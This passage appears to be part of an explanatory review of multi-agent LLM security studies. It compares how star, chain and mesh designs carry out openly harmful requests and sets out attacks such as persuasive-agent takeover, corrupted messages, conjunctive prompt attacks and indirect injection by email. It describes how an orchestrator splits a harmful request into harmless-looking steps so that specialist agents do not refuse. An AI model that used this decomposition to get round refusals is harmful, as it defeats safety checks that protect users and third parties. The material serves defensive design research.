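In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the attacker is the user, who openly asks the system to do something harmful. The researchers adapted three existing tests, in which agents controlled a browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer, and gave the same specialist roles to a star, a chain and a mesh. The table shows how often systems running GPT-4o completed the harmful task, with their success on ordinary tasks in brackets:

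| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% (93%) | 9% (58%) | 5% (2%) |
| Star | 31% (98%) | 18% (48%) | 9% (0%) |
| Chain | 16% (95%) | 43% (56%) | 16% (0%) |
| Mesh | 7% (81%) | 21% (54%) | 14% (0%) |

The star was the most dangerous design for browsing. Its orchestrator split the request into steps such as opening a page or filling in a field, and each specialist received only its own harmless-looking step. Agents in the mesh received the whole goal, so any of them could recognise it as harmful and refuse.

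On the coding tasks, the chain was the worst by far. It passed work from a designer to a programmer, then a reviewer, then a tester, and the researchers suggest that this familiar order made a harmful request look like a normal specification. The star completed 28 of 160 tasks and the mesh completed 33, which is too small a difference to rank them. The desktop test had only 44 harmful tasks, and its three multi-agent designs differed by no more than three tasks.

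In the browser test, the way the orchestrator divided the work mattered more than the hub itself. When the orchestrator gave the work to one general agent, the star completed only 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than the single agent working without a hub. A star with two specialists completed 38%.

The mesh completed few harmful tasks in the browser test, but it also completed fewer ordinary ones until its agents could see one another's full history. It then completed 98% of the ordinary tasks and still only 8% of the harmful ones. More information doesn't reliably make a hub safer, though. When the star's agents shared their full history, its harmful completions rose slightly in the browser test and from 18% to 24% in the code test.

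The choice of model mattered more than the shape of the network. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any design and none of the harmful coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. A developer who uses a model with strong safety training therefore has less to gain from changing the network, at least when a request is openly harmful. The study didn't include hostile web pages, compromised agents, or hubs with a separate safety check.

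### Why the studies disagree

These experiments introduced different faults in different places, so their results are not competing answers to one question:

| Study | Fault | Where it starts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | Honest mistakes | Any agent | Hub and direct links complete about as many tasks |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Inserted biased answers | Hub or spoke | A faulty hub changes more decisions than a faulty spoke |
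| Abedini and colleagues | A persistent, persuasive agent | Hub or spoke | One agent can take over a star or a mesh |
| *MESA* | Corrupted messages | One link | A mesh resists better than a chain |
| *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* | Harmful request | User | The riskiest shape depends on the task |

An orchestrator can reduce honest mistakes while making harmful requests easier to carry out. It finds mistakes by comparing the agents' results, and dividing the work gives it more results to compare. But dividing a harmful request also hides its purpose from the agents that carry it out.

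The ranking also depends on how many messages an attack needs. Chains did badly when one false answer was enough, because each agent depended on the one before it. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied an attack that works only if a particular piece of text reaches a compromised agent. Stars were often highly vulnerable, while in chains the text was less likely to arrive.

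The different results for browsing and code are harder to explain, because they come from one study with the same attacker and the same main model. The two tests used different tools, and the researchers divided them among the agents differently. In the browser test, each specialist had its own tool, whereas several of the coding agents could run Python. The researchers suggest that this overlap may have made the coding system safer, but they did not test this separately.

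The experiments also provide little evidence about hubs that enforce fixed rules, because the orchestrators that checked for mistakes and those that divided up the harmful requests were all language models. A hub that only forwards messages should behave more like a mesh, as in the calculation with *q* = 1. A hub that uses ordinary code to block certain payments could prevent that particular harm better than any of these systems, regardless of the agents' judgment.

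### When one agent is enough

For many tasks, the best alternative to a hub is a single agent rather than a mesh. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised or decentralised teams. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a single agent completed fewer harmful tasks than most of the multi-agent designs. A single-agent system also has no messages between agents for an attacker to corrupt.

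Neither study tested indirect injection, though. A single agent that reads a hostile email may also have access to the user's files and payments. Dividing the work among agents can limit the damage, unless the orchestrator is compromised by a control-flow attack like those described earlier.

A firm that wants an assistant to summarise its own reports could reasonably use one agent with read-only access. If the assistant must also read email from strangers and make payments, the firm has a security reason to give those jobs to separate agents, even if a single agent would complete more tasks.
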